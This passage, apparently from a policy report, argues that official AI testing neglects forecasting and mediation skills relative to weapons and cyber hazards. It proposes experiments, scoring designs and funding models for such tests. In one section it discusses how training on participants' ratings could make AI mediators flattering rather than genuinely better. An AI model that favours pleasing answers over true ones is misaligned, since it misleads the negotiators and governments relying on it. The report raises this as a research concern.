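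Conclusions about models' forecasting skill also depend on the measure used. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) ranked models by accuracy, by how well their stated confidence matched the outcomes, and by the return from betting on their forecasts, and the order changed with the measure. *Beyond Brier*, an unreviewed preprint, measured how much models' forecasts add to a public market price. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, the improvement stayed close to zero. Adding a model's forecast raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by a factor of only about 1.001. A good market leaves little to add, so this is weak evidence about skill on questions that no market covers.

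The tests described earlier provide little data for checking whether mediation and strategic judgement correlate with general ability. The only hint of a link is that larger models generally played Diplomacy better.

A direct check would be to run the same mediation test on 20 to 30 models and compare the results with their ECI scores. Many of the models should have been released within a few months of each other, so that any correlation is not due to differences in age.

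### What people believe

Unequal testing could mislead people about which capabilities lead, but the available surveys barely address whether it does. In the surveys that Sarma and colleagues review, experts estimate when AI will outperform people at every task or when it could take over all jobs. Neither estimate shows whether an expert thinks AI is further ahead in biology than in mediation.

Respondents to these surveys do not appear to have been asked to rank forecasting against hazard capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute came closer in 2026, when it asked superforecasters about ForecastBench through LEAP, its survey panel on AI, but views on one forecasting benchmark cannot show that ranking. Good Judgment complains that some headlines went further than the findings.

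Public debate suggests that at least some people who follow forecasting closely were more likely to overrate AI's ability than to overlook it. In early July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that AI superforecasters had arrived, shortly before the Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity. Good Judgment had been arguing since April that commentators were claiming too much. Their views are a poor guide to what ministers or diplomats believe, because most officials do not read forecasting leaderboards.

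Official reports could encourage readers to rank AI capabilities even if the reports state no ranking. UK AISI's trends report opens by showing progress in cyber, autonomy, and chemistry and biology side by side, and lists milestones for those three areas. UK AISI specifies that abilities are improving "across all tested domains", but a reader who misses the word "tested" might conclude that AI is most advanced in those three areas. Nobody appears to have measured how many readers make this mistake.

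### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test this with two linked experiments. In the first, participants would see test results for two unnamed skills that improve at exactly the same rate. One skill would have monthly results with full elicitation, and the other would have yearly results with a ten-point shortfall, as in the example above. Participants would say which skill reached a score of 60 first, or that the two reached it together, and would earn a bonus for the right answer. Half of them would also receive a plain description of how the testers worked. Because the researchers would know the right answer, they could measure how often people make the mistake and whether the description prevents it.

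The second experiment would use real reports and, if possible, civil servants. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to read one of four texts:

- a summary of official hazard results
- the same summary with independent forecasting results in the same format
- the hazard summary with one added sentence listing skills that the testers did not examine
- a text of similar length about something other than AI's abilities

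Each participant would then estimate when AI first matched, or will match, a working professional at three hazard capabilities and three coordination skills. Participants could answer "Don't know." The researchers should vary the wording of the questions, because Sarma and colleagues report that rewording the same question has shifted experts' estimates by 10 to 15 years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between two texts, they would need about 250 people per text (2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.25)² = 251), or 1,000 in total.

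The comparison between the first and last texts matters most. If people who read only hazard results give later dates for mediation than people who read about something else, reading the summary has changed their view of a skill it does not cover. If they give the same dates for mediation but earlier ones for biology, they have just learned something about biology. A rise in "don't know" answers for mediation would be the best result, because it would mean readers had noticed the gap in the evidence.

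## Arguments for and against testing hazards first

Testing hazards more than coordination skills can be a sensible use of a small budget, even if it gives people a distorted picture of AI's abilities. There are good reasons to test hazards first, and they justify a large imbalance, but they give much weaker support for leaving forecasting out of official testing altogether. It is harder to decide whether to test mediation and strategic judgement, because testers can score only parts of them.

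### Unequal stakes

If testers overlook a model's ability to help make a weapon, the developer may release it without adequate safeguards, and nobody can undo any deaths that follow. If they overlook its ability to mediate, negotiators carry on as before and can still start using the model a year later. False alarms about hazards also do harm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) mentions needless limits on useful models, though a developer can lift these, and a loss of trust in the test when a real danger appears.

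Hazard results can also lead directly to action. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and therefore needed stronger safeguards. A high score on a mediation test would not lead to comparable action. One participant in the forum thread *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV* ("EV" means expected value), which Charlie Guthmann (2026) started in February, doubts that even hazard results matter much, because companies have released models that might have crossed a danger threshold. A later statement from OpenAI counts against this view. In November the company said that it pauses internal training or holds back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

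Failures to coordinate could also be catastrophic, however. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 how likely various AI risks were to cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts' average estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyber-attacks, and 16.6% for "competitive dynamics", meaning races in which developers or states rush out unsafe systems. Such a race is a failure to coordinate, and good mediation might help prevent it. The figures are opinions with wide, overlapping confidence intervals. The dangerous capabilities category also includes persuasion and political strategy, so it does not match the hazard capabilities exactly.

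A mediation test prevents harm less directly than a hazard test, because negotiators have to adopt the model first. Suppose the first hazard test of a new model has a 5% chance of revealing a danger that the developer would have missed, and the resulting safeguards cut the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. On average, the test lowers the risk by 0.1 points (0.05 × 2). A mediation test might have the same 5% chance of revealing a useful skill, but there may be only a 10% chance that negotiators then use the model. If using it also cuts the risk by two points, the test lowers the risk by 0.01 points on average, a tenth as much.

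In this invented example, the hazard test should come first, but further hazard tests of the same model will probably find less. If each test lowers the risk half as much as the one before, the fifth lowers it by about 0.006 points, less than the first mediation test would. Higher stakes therefore justify testing hazards first, but they don't justify testing only hazards unless the budget runs out after about four tests.

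Knowing what AI help is available could also change a decision about a pause. Suppose two governments are considering a joint pause in AI training while they negotiate limits. Pausing would lose them 10 units of value, and an agreement would gain them 30. If they have a 20% chance of agreeing, they lose 4 units on average by pausing (0.2 × 30 − 10). If an AI mediator raised the chance to 50%, they would gain 5 units on average. The governments would therefore need to know whether the mediator works before deciding. This argument applies mainly to bargains between rivals, because a company that pauses on its own to improve its safeguards does not need to reach an agreement.

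*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends weighing what a test can reveal against the burden it imposes, and starting with cheap, unobtrusive methods. Forecasting is a good candidate for testing by that standard, since testers can score it automatically and one person built a tournament-winning bot for a couple of thousand dollars.

### Leaving useful skills to the market

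One argument for testing hazards first is that governments should spend their limited testing money on abilities that no buyer will check. No legitimate customer wants help with a biological weapon, so the market will not test for it. Forecasting and negotiation tools do have customers, who can test the tools themselves. An insurer can compare a model's storm forecasts with the damage that follows, and a retailer can try a bargaining agent on a few suppliers. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* finds clear commercial incentives to adopt faster and cheaper negotiation and arbitration.

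But the retailer has little reason to publish its results, because its competitors would benefit. It will also measure its own savings, whereas a mediator would want to know whether the suppliers gained too.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses a formal model to explain why private producers spend too little on good benchmarks. In the model, spending more on a benchmark makes it more valid and therefore more valuable to society, but the producer captures only a share of that value.

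Best for society: V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

Best for the producer: α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

The left side of each equation is the benefit of investing slightly more, and the right side is the extra cost. Because α is less than 1, the producer invests too little. For example, if a benchmark's value rises with the square root of the money spent on it, a producer who captures half the value will spend a quarter of the ideal amount (0.5²), and one who captures a tenth will spend 1%.

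This result applies to hazard tests as well, so it doesn't show that the market neglects coordination skills in particular. Whether it does depends on how much of the value a producer can capture. A company that sells forecasts to investors can charge for accuracy, but a producer of tools for mediation between states can capture very little of their value. There are only about 200 governments, few of them are in peace talks at any time, and most of the people who benefit from avoiding a war pay nothing for the mediator. Forethought also expects diplomats to adopt coordination tools more slowly than businesses will.

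The market argument is therefore strong for short-range forecasting and commercial bargaining but weak for peace talks. Even where private testing is good, the public may not see the results. A contributor to the forum thread *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?* suggests that AI developers already have internal benchmarks, so public ones mainly inform everyone else.

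### What testers can score

Some skills may go untested because nobody knows how to score them. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the hazards the company tracks as areas with mature evaluations. A policy like this favours skills people already know how to measure.

Ceasefire talks illustrate the three obstacles that Pozniak and Sania call representation, inference and specification. A party can create new moves, such as bringing in a third state or dissolving the commission meant to enforce the terms. A general who insists on a buffer zone of at least 15 km may be bluffing. If a ceasefire lasts a year but prevents 50,000 people from returning home, the parties will disagree about whether it succeeded.

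A forecasting question about whether the ceasefire will still be in force on 1 June avoids most of these problems. The model can only give a probability, the outcome will be public, and the sole aim is accuracy.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an essay on tools that help people work out what is true, makes a similar distinction. Forecasts provide a clear signal of quality, but conceptual research mostly does not, because people are poor judges of whether an explanation has clarified something or merely feels satisfying. Very long-range forecasts fall in between, since they have definite answers that arrive too late to be useful. Forethought also suggests training models only on data from before a strict cutoff date, so that researchers could test forecasting methods on past events without the answers being in the training data.

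The lack of right answers in mediation is a weaker reason not to test it than it may seem, because hazard testers have a similar problem. They cannot release a pathogen or attack a real hospital, so they use written protocols, stand-in viruses and simulated networks. They accept imperfect substitutes because the dangers are serious. Forethought expects most tools to become fairly useful before the lack of clear answers holds them back. A rough test could probably tell a useless AI mediator from a decent one, even if it could not pick the best of several good ones.

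### Bounded tasks

The smaller diplomatic tasks that Pozniak and Sania propose include reviewing drafts, listing options, mapping the parties and their constraints, detecting signs of escalation and monitoring compliance. Each task produces a document that someone can check, and a person remains responsible for the decision that follows.

Researchers would write a task card for each type of task. For escalation, the card would specify the scenario, the signals, the distortions and when the model should be uncertain. It would also define the human's role and separate what testers can score directly from what experts must judge and what nobody can settle. The table shows a possible card for a crisis between two invented states.

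| Part of the card | Example |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Norland announces a military exercise near its border with Sudland. The model reads 40 reports from the past ten days. |
| Output | The probability that Norland will fire across the border within seven days, with a source for each claim |
| Signals | Norland moves field hospitals towards the border and cancels soldiers' leave. |
| Distortions | The reports include a forged radio message, and three newspapers repeat the same unverified rumour. |
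| Uncertainty | Clouds hide a tank brigade for two days. The model should say that it doesn't know where the brigade is and refer the question to an analyst. |
| Human role | An analyst checks the assessment and decides whether to warn the minister. |
| Scored directly | Correct sources, missed attacks, false alarms and the effect of the forgery |
| Judged by experts | Whether the model weighed the signals sensibly and kept important caveats |
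| Left unresolved | Whether a warning would have calmed the crisis or made it worse |

Testers can measure the forgery's effect without knowing what Norland would have done by running the case twice, with and without the forged message. If the message raises the model's probability from 20% to 70%, the forgery has fooled it. They can also remove the genuine report about the field hospitals and check that the probability falls.

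Invented crises cannot reliably measure a model's accuracy, because the author of each crisis also decides how it ends. A good score may only show that the model thinks like the author. Testers would need unresolved questions about real borders, or past crises with the names changed, though a model might recognise the past crises.

Attacks are rare, which makes warnings harder to score. Suppose Norland opens fire in 10 out of 1,000 tense weeks. A model that warns of nine of the attacks, and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other weeks, will issue about 59 warnings (9 + 0.05 × 990). Only 15% of them will be correct. A model that puts the probability of an attack at 1% every week will never warn anyone, yet its Brier score will be about 0.01, which looks excellent. Testers should therefore report missed attacks and false alarms separately.

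A model could do well on all these tasks and still be a poor mediator, because none of them involves dealing with the parties. The results would mainly help a ministry decide which paperwork it could hand to a model.

### Dual use

A test that helps developers improve an AI system's negotiation skills may also help them build systems that are better at extortion. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help companies fix prices and criminals organise, especially if the tools keep conversations confidential. Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that better evaluation could improve systems used for coercion or deception. In the escalation example, publishing the forgeries that fooled leading models would help an army disguise a surprise attack.

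Coordination skills are dual-use, but so are many hazard capabilities, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes, and official testers keep their sensitive questions private. Pozniak and Sania suggest controlled access for sensitive foreign policy tests. Forethought argues that someone will almost certainly build coordination tools anyway, and that the rest of society could use them to resist harmful groups, but it still considers the balance of benefits and harms an open question.

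The scoring rule can reduce or increase the danger. Counting both sides' gains is better than counting one agent's share, but it can reward collusion. Suppose agents for two rival sellers agree to raise a price from £10 to £12, and customers still buy 1,000 units. The agents get a high joint score because the sellers gain £2,000, but the customers lose £2,000. A peace agreement can also benefit two governments at the expense of people who had no part in the talks. Testers should therefore also count losses to outsiders.

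Dual use is a good reason to restrict access to some tests and to change what other tests reward, but not a good reason to avoid testing openly run group discussions, where Forethought thinks the potential for misuse is low.

### Tests as training targets

Developers can use a test to improve the skill it measures. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. BlueDot points out that a test's questions can become the tasks and its rubric can supply the scores, so anyone who builds a good test has already built most of a training environment. BlueDot thinks two people could produce a first batch in about a month.

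Developers already spend heavily to improve their models' benchmark scores. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) cites reports that companies have spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top results on tests such as ARC-AGI.

Tests for hazards can be misused to make models more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that a safety benchmark may rate a more capable model as worse because it can help design weapons that an older model could not. Someone who wanted a model with that ability could train one on the benchmark's questions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly cautions that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

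Advocates of coordination skills see the same effect as a benefit. Forethought expects good measures to speed up progress because developers will aim for them and models can sometimes learn from them automatically, as the Go program AlphaGo did by playing against itself.

Developers cannot train on a set of questions and then rely on the same questions for an accurate measurement. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) relates this to Goodhart's law, under which people can exploit a measure once it becomes a target. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a question loses its power to distinguish between leading AI systems in proportion to its exposure to training, so a question with an exposure of 0.8 keeps only a fifth of its power. Training and accurate measurement therefore require separate sets of questions, an open one for training and a secret one for measurement.

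One objection is that such tests would speed up AI in general. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that people who see more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI should speed up public progress towards such AI only in extreme circumstances. In *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV*, one participant suggests that benchmarks attract investment by making progress more visible, and help companies learn to build more powerful systems.

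Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) replies that negotiation tools are peripheral to core AI progress. They might attract investment but would also draw skilled people away from other AI work, so their net effect on AI progress is probably very small. Forethought accepts that other applications could speed up AI more, and would weigh their benefits against the preparation time lost. Forecasting is probably less peripheral than mediation, because training a model to forecast also trains it to find and weigh evidence. BlueDot's warning against presenting general abilities as safety work therefore applies more strongly to forecasting than to mediation.

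The usual replies conflict somewhat. If developers' private benchmarks are already so good that a public test hardly speeds up AI, then a public mediation test may hardly speed up mediation either. Both replies can hold if developers test mediation much less than general skills. That seems likely, but outsiders cannot confirm it while the tests remain private.

A more serious objection for mediation is that training can reward persuasive answers over true ones. Forethought raises this concern about training models on what people find helpful. Suppose a participant's rating of a draft compromise is the sum of its real quality and its flattery, which vary independently and follow bell curves. When a developer selects drafts with higher ratings, the average share of the improvement that reflects real quality is:

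Share = variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of flattery)

If the two variances are equal, half of the improvement is real, but if flattery has three times the variance, only a quarter is. Testers could reduce the problem by checking the facts in each draft and asking months later whether both sides had kept the agreement. Otherwise, developers who train on the ratings could make their mediation tools more pleasing but not much better.

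### Whether governments should grade political judgement

A government that scores strategic judgement has to decide what good judgement is. An official test might include a question about how a small country should respond to a blockade by a larger neighbour, and officials from the two countries would probably prefer different answers. Developers who wanted a high score would train their models to agree with the graders, and other governments might buy those models without knowing whose preferences had shaped the advice.

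Pozniak and Sania note that critics may object to any benchmarking of foreign policy because it can oversimplify contested judgements and remove people from decisions about values. Esposito and Zhang argue that whoever controls benchmarks has power over the public account of AI progress. Official approval could also continue after it stops being useful. Forethought warns that an early but mediocre tool can win people's trust and become hard to replace.

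These are strong reasons not to publish an official ranking of models by their wisdom in foreign affairs, and Pozniak and Sania also reject a single ranking for diplomacy as a whole. They are much weaker reasons not to test narrower skills. IARPA scored forecasts about who would become Russia's president without endorsing a candidate. A grader can likewise check whether a model cited the right clause of a treaty without supporting the treaty.

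Some tasks fall between these extremes. To judge whether a list of policy options is complete, testers could recruit graders from rival parties or countries and publish their disagreements as well as the average score. Pozniak and Sania also want evaluations to specify whose objectives they represent, which harms they cover, what information they omit and where people must remain responsible.

Two governments in a dispute are unlikely to accept an AI mediator that only one of them has tested. They might accept results from an independent organisation that lets both inspect its procedures but keeps the test questions secret. Forethought suggests that public-spirited organisations with little money could focus on evaluating tools for working out what is true, which may cost less than building them. Such organisations could also test AI mediators that others build.

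## Who pays for tests of coordination skills, and who could

Independent organisations need funding, preferably for many years, to test AI forecasters and mediators. One American philanthropy has paid for much of the public testing of AI forecasting. Mediation seems to have no comparable funder, and even forecasting lost its dedicated fund in 2026.

### The money behind the forecasting tests

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy called Open Philanthropy until 2025, made three of its grants through a single call for projects that test language models on consequential real-world tasks. Metaculus got $532,400 for tournaments between models and people (Open Philanthropy, *Metaculus Forecasting Tournaments*). The forecasting company FutureSearch got $606,600 for a free public benchmark on geopolitical events (Open Philanthropy, *FutureSearch Benchmark for Language Model Forecasting*). The Forecasting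 Research Institute, which is behind ForecastBench, got $100,000 to develop a benchmark with Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory (Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark*). The three grants total about $1.24 million.

The philanthropy classified all three under potential risks from advanced AI. At least one funder concerned about AI risk therefore considers forecasting scores worth paying for, although government institutes with the same concern have published none.

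Larger grants support the organisations that run the tests. Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $10.08 million in general support and granted $2.75 million to improve Metaculus' forecasting website (*Metaculus Platform Development 2024*). Neither figure shows the cost of testing AI, because both organisations do other work. For example, the institute runs a panel of experts who forecast AI progress, and Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* lists a separate $1.07 million for that over two years.

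AI companies pay part of the cost in kind. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated model credits for Metaculus' summer 2026 tournament, and AskNews, a search company, supplied news searches. Metaculus (2026) expected to ask entrants to use fewer OpenAI credits because those had been running out faster than the others. If entrants switch to another company's models because its credits are still available, fewer of the best bots will use OpenAI's models, for reasons unrelated to the models' skill. Metaculus limits this problem by also running all the major models itself with a fixed prompt.

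### Who pays for the foreign policy and mediation tests

The think tank CSIS built its benchmark of foreign policy decisions with the evaluation team of the data company Scale AI, according to Scale AI's *Scale CSIS Foreign Policy Benchmark*. The benchmark came from the think tank's Futures Lab, whose supporters include the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the UN's migration agency, the Carnegie Corporation, Lockheed Martin, Meta and Scale AI. CSIS's *Futures Lab* does not list how much each supporter gave, so outsiders cannot tell who paid for most of the benchmark. The Pentagon's AI office also funds the lab's experiments with ChatGPT and DeepSeek on questions of war and peace, according to WBHM's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*

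Meta therefore supports a lab that has tested a Meta model. There is no sign that this support led to a flattering result, since Llama was among the models that recommended escalation most often. But readers would want to know how much an AI company gives to a lab that tests its models, just as they would want to know how much a bank had paid towards its own credit rating.

Google DeepMind itself ran the Habermas Machine experiments on mediation, and a company that tests its own system can stop when it loses interest. None of the grants above pays for a test of mediation.

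### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund stopped operating on 30 March 2026. Coefficient Giving still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, including one called Navigating Transformative AI.

The fund's last open call was for AI that improves forecasting and sound reasoning. Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8–10 million, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years. It closed the call in February 2026 and then announced that it would probably fund fewer projects than planned, according to its *Request for Proposals*.

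The call required applicants proposing new accuracy tests to make a strong case that theirs would improve on ForecastBench, the Metaculus tournaments and Bench to the Future. Coefficient Giving was more interested in tests of relevance, meaning whether an AI system's forecasts would help somebody decide what to do. Learning that a candidate's chance of winning has risen from 45% to 60% rarely helps anyone decide what to do, but a forecast of emissions with and without a carbon tax might. Coefficient Giving also preferred to fund tests of reasoning that researchers would keep updating with new models, which is one of the conditions for comparable testing.

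Some critics question whether forecasting deserves charitable money. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an essay by a former top forecaster on the prediction website Manifold, estimates that the effective altruism movement has spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He finds little evidence that this spending led to better decisions, and argues that if forecasts were useful, donors would mostly pay teams to forecast important questions. Instead, they have mostly paid for platforms and tools.

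The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its research had informed important decisions, though confidentiality prevents it from publishing many of the details. The institute shows its confidential cases to its funders, which may reassure them, but nobody else can check those cases. The institute's head also wants funders to treat "AI measurement" as its own field.

The criticism applies more to human forecasting than to tests of AI. A ministry that has never used human forecasters might still use an AI system that costs a few dollars per question, and somebody would have to check that system first. But if officials ignore good forecasts whatever their source, a more accurate leaderboard will not change their decisions. A funder could test whether forecasts affect decisions by giving AI forecasts to some teams in a ministry but not others and comparing what they decide.

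The fund's closure was not due to a shortage of money at Coefficient Giving, whose total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. In October 2026 it gave $22.7 million to Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. This was more than twice the most it had planned to spend on the forecasting call. Coefficient Giving still funds AI measurement generously, so it might be interested in a well-designed test of mediation if the applicant presented the work as measurement.

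### Possible payers

| Payer | Motive | Independence | Access to unreleased models | Ability to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropies | Strong at a few | High | None of their own | Grants usually last a few years at most |
| Government testing institutes | Weak under current mandates | High towards companies, lower towards ministers | Best | Good, if budgets hold |
| Research agencies | Strong while a programme lasts | High | By agreement | Programmes end |
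| Foreign ministries and the UN | Strong, as users | Low for one ministry, higher for the UN | Little | Good once they rely on the tools |
| AI companies | Better products | Low | Full, but only to their own models | As long as the test is useful to them |

Philanthropies have the most freedom to fund tests of a skill that poses no obvious danger, but only a few of them support this work. Coefficient Giving has funded Metaculus, FutureSearch and the maker of ForecastBench, so a change in its priorities could weaken several forecasting tests in the same year.

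Other philanthropies could share the cost. The Cooperative AI Foundation supports research on cooperation involving AI systems, and mediation fits its purpose better than that of most safety funds. Schmidt Sciences funds AI research more broadly. The Future of Life Foundation helps start new organisations, which would suit a testing body that doesn't exist yet. EA Funds, which pools donations from the effective altruism movement, launched a Transformative AI Fund in 2026 that lists forecasting among the areas it supports. The fund describes forecasting as supporting AI safety and governance, so an applicant would have to explain how the test helps with either.

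A testing institute that lacks the staff or expertise could pay outsiders to run tests, as UK AISI did when it paid for RAND's trial of AI help with cyber-attacks. UK AISI could also commission a university to run a mediation trial, and use its agreements with developers to get models before release. The obstacle is a lack of motive, since its mandate centres on risk.

Research agencies are better at starting tests than at keeping them going. IARPA ended both its forecasting programmes before language models could compete, and ARIA has planned only three years of funding for its Arena. An agency could keep a test running after its own funding ends by agreeing at the outset which institute will take over the test, its questions and its contracts with experts.

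Foreign ministries have the most direct use for the test results. They already use AI for routine work such as speech-writing, and WBHM reports growing interest in using it for high-stakes decisions. A ministry could test models on its own past negotiations, which no outside tester can see. It would have reasons to keep good results secret, because a rival could buy the same model. The UN has less need for secrecy, and each side in a conflict is more likely to trust the UN's tests than its opponent's. The UN's migration agency already supports the lab behind the CSIS benchmark, though it may not have paid for the benchmark itself.

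### Selling tests to AI companies

Developers might buy tests of coordination skills as training environments. BlueDot suggests offering a company a small sample first. The company might then buy a set of about 100 problems, check their quality and ask for more. To find good problems, BlueDot recommends asking specialists to spend a couple of weeks logging every time an AI tool frustrates them. A team of mediators could easily do this. One might note that a model proposed a compromise on custody before asking either parent about school holidays, and that failure could become a task.

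The seller would have to keep a separate, secret set of questions for measurement, and could use its income to test every company's models on that set. This works only if the seller writes both sets to the same standard and never sells the secret one, even when it is short of money.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many AI assessors are small enough to need money from the companies they assess. An assessor may also hold shares in a company it examines or hope to work there later. Koivula and Tlaie compare these conflicts of interest to the Enron case, in which the auditor earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud. They also cite research finding that such incentives bias financial audits in management's favour.

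Assessors need the companies' cooperation too. The balance of power between outside evaluators and the companies they assess is lopsided, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, outsiders can't rely on informal contacts for access. A funder should ask for a written agreement stating which models testers will receive, how long before release, and whether they may publish a bad result.

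Customers could also pressure companies to accept independent tests. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute to promote outside safety audits. He expects insurers and large business customers to demand them, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Similarly, a court that planned to send small claims to an AI mediator might refuse to buy any system without results from an independent test of its mediation skills.

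### Programmes open in late 2026

In late 2026, an applicant seeking money for a mediation test had few obvious funders to ask. Coefficient Giving's call had closed, and its remaining forecasting grants now compete with other AI work. The Transformative AI Fund mentions forecasting but expects only a small minority of its grants to fall outside safety, governance and the areas that support them.

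Researchers had more chances to use existing tests than to fund new ones. Metaculus' main tournament is always open to new entrants, but its prizes are for bots, not test design. NIST's evaluation platform accepts private datasets, but somebody still has to pay to build them. ARIA's Arena should open in early 2027.

### Widening a mandate or creating a new body

The cheapest institutional option is to ask an existing office to do more. Under the American government's AI Action Plan, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies compare how allies and adversaries adopt AI. *AI Benchmarking and the Future of Foreign Policy*, from the think tank CSIS, proposes adding to these comparisons tests of foreign policy tasks, such as analysing escalation and assessing diplomatic strategies. CSIS also wants to know whether a model gives different advice in different languages. Its *AI Biases in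 Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* calls for routine testing through partnerships between government and private organisations, with CSIS's own benchmark as an example.

CSIS has an interest in the adoption of its own benchmark, but the proposal would save the agencies from having to build a new institution. The drawback is the purpose of the comparisons. An office that studies adversaries may test whether a model helps America gain an advantage and not whether it helps two sides settle. It may also classify the results.

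Congress has considered larger changes to CAISI. Transformer reports that a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for the centre. Another bill would order a study of whether to move it out of NIST, and some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State. A move to the State Department would put the testers in the same organisation as the country's negotiators, who could supply realistic cases and judge the answers, but it would also separate the testers further from NIST's technical staff. As of mid-2026, none of these changes was close to happening.

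The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre for the Commerce Department. Such centres can hire from the same pool as industry while staying independent of commercial interests. The laboratory would evaluate AI models in general, so testing coordination skills could fit its remit more easily than that of a body devoted to catastrophic risk.

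New bodies are expensive, however. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that an enlarged American centre with secure computing facilities would cost $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up. That centre would mainly test for catastrophic risks. Tests of forecasting and mediation need little of that security. A private body can also be much smaller. Brundage's institute, for example, was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff. If each cost $350,000 a year, IFP's estimate for a technical employee at CAISI, the $13 million would last about two years and eight months.

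### A pooled fund

Several payers could instead contribute to one fund, which would hire the testers. The German inspection bodies known as TÜV began in a similar way. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, as Koivula and Tlaie describe. Each member had a reason to pay because their own boiler might explode.

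The case for paying is weaker for tests of mediation. A ministry that contributes nothing can still read the published results, so every ministry would prefer the others to pay. Philanthropies could reduce this problem by matching contributions. If a fund needed $2.2 million a year and philanthropies matched ministries dollar for dollar, five ministries could cover their half with $220,000 each. If one then left, the fund would lose $440,000, including the matching money, which is a fifth of its income. A reserve of one year's spending would give the fund time to find a replacement.

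The fund would also need rules about who chooses the tests. A ministry should not be able to remove a test case because its preferred model did badly. Contributors could approve the broad subjects and the budget, and leave the questions, graders and publication to an independent panel.

Such a fund would not automatically get access to unreleased models. It might persuade developers to provide them by offering all of them the same terms and a fixed publication date. Otherwise, it could test models after their release, which would delay detection, and ask an institute such as UK AISI to run the same tasks on new models before release.

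### The proposed evaluation clearinghouse

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organisation, published a more formal plan for separating AI testers from the companies' money. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that Congress create a federal body to oversee private auditors. The body would accredit auditors who met minimum standards, collect fees from companies that chose to take part, and use the money to support a market of auditors. It would also assign an auditor to each job, so a developer could not choose the one it expected to be most lenient.

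The federation prefers overseeing private auditors to having government agencies do all the testing, because it expects recent Supreme Court decisions to reduce federal agencies' independence and expertise. The plan's weakest point may be that the fee is voluntary. A company that expects a bad result could stay out, and the clearinghouse may hesitate to offend the few large companies it depends on for fees.

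The clearinghouse would probably not cover coordination skills by default, because the federation designed it to check claims about safety. An auditor might examine whether a model helps with weapons or evades control, but would have no obvious reason to measure how well it forecasts droughts.

The federation notes that drug companies cannot certify for themselves that a new drug is "safe and effective", a comparison that suggests a broader scope for the clearinghouse. Regulators check effectiveness because patients can be harmed by relying on a safe drug that does not work. An ineffective AI mediator could do similar harm if two governments relied on it and let a ceasefire lapse. The clearinghouse could cover such cases if its standards applied to any claim of expert performance that a company makes to public customers. A company that advertised superforecaster-level accuracy would then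 have to accept an independent test of the claim.

This addition would still leave out skills that no company advertises. The clearinghouse also wouldn't pay for the basic research needed to design a mediation test unless Congress allowed it to spend fees on developing new methods.

Under a related plan, licensed private organisations would verify whether AI systems meet safety standards that the government sets. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes this as voluntary for companies. The Great American AI Act, as drafted, would require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor, though not to follow the auditor's recommendations. The standards would again concern safety, so tests of coordination skills would need a separate mandate or separate funding.

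### A sample yearly budget

Tests of forecasting and mediation would cost far less than most of these institutions. The forecasting test in this example uses Metaculus' design. Ten experts answer 100 questions in each of three seasons, and outside developers compete for prizes. Metaculus offers $175,000 in prizes a year.

In the mediation trial, 1,000 people form 500 pairs and bargain over a small sum of real money. A third of the pairs get an AI mediator, a third get a professional mediator and a third get none. Each person attends an online session and, six months later, answers questions about whether the other side kept the agreement.

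| Cost | Forecasting test | Mediation trial |
|---|---|---|
| Two staff at $350,000 each | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Expert forecasters or mediators | 3,000 answers × 1 hour × $100 = $300,000 | 167 disputes × 3 hours × $200 = about $100,000 |
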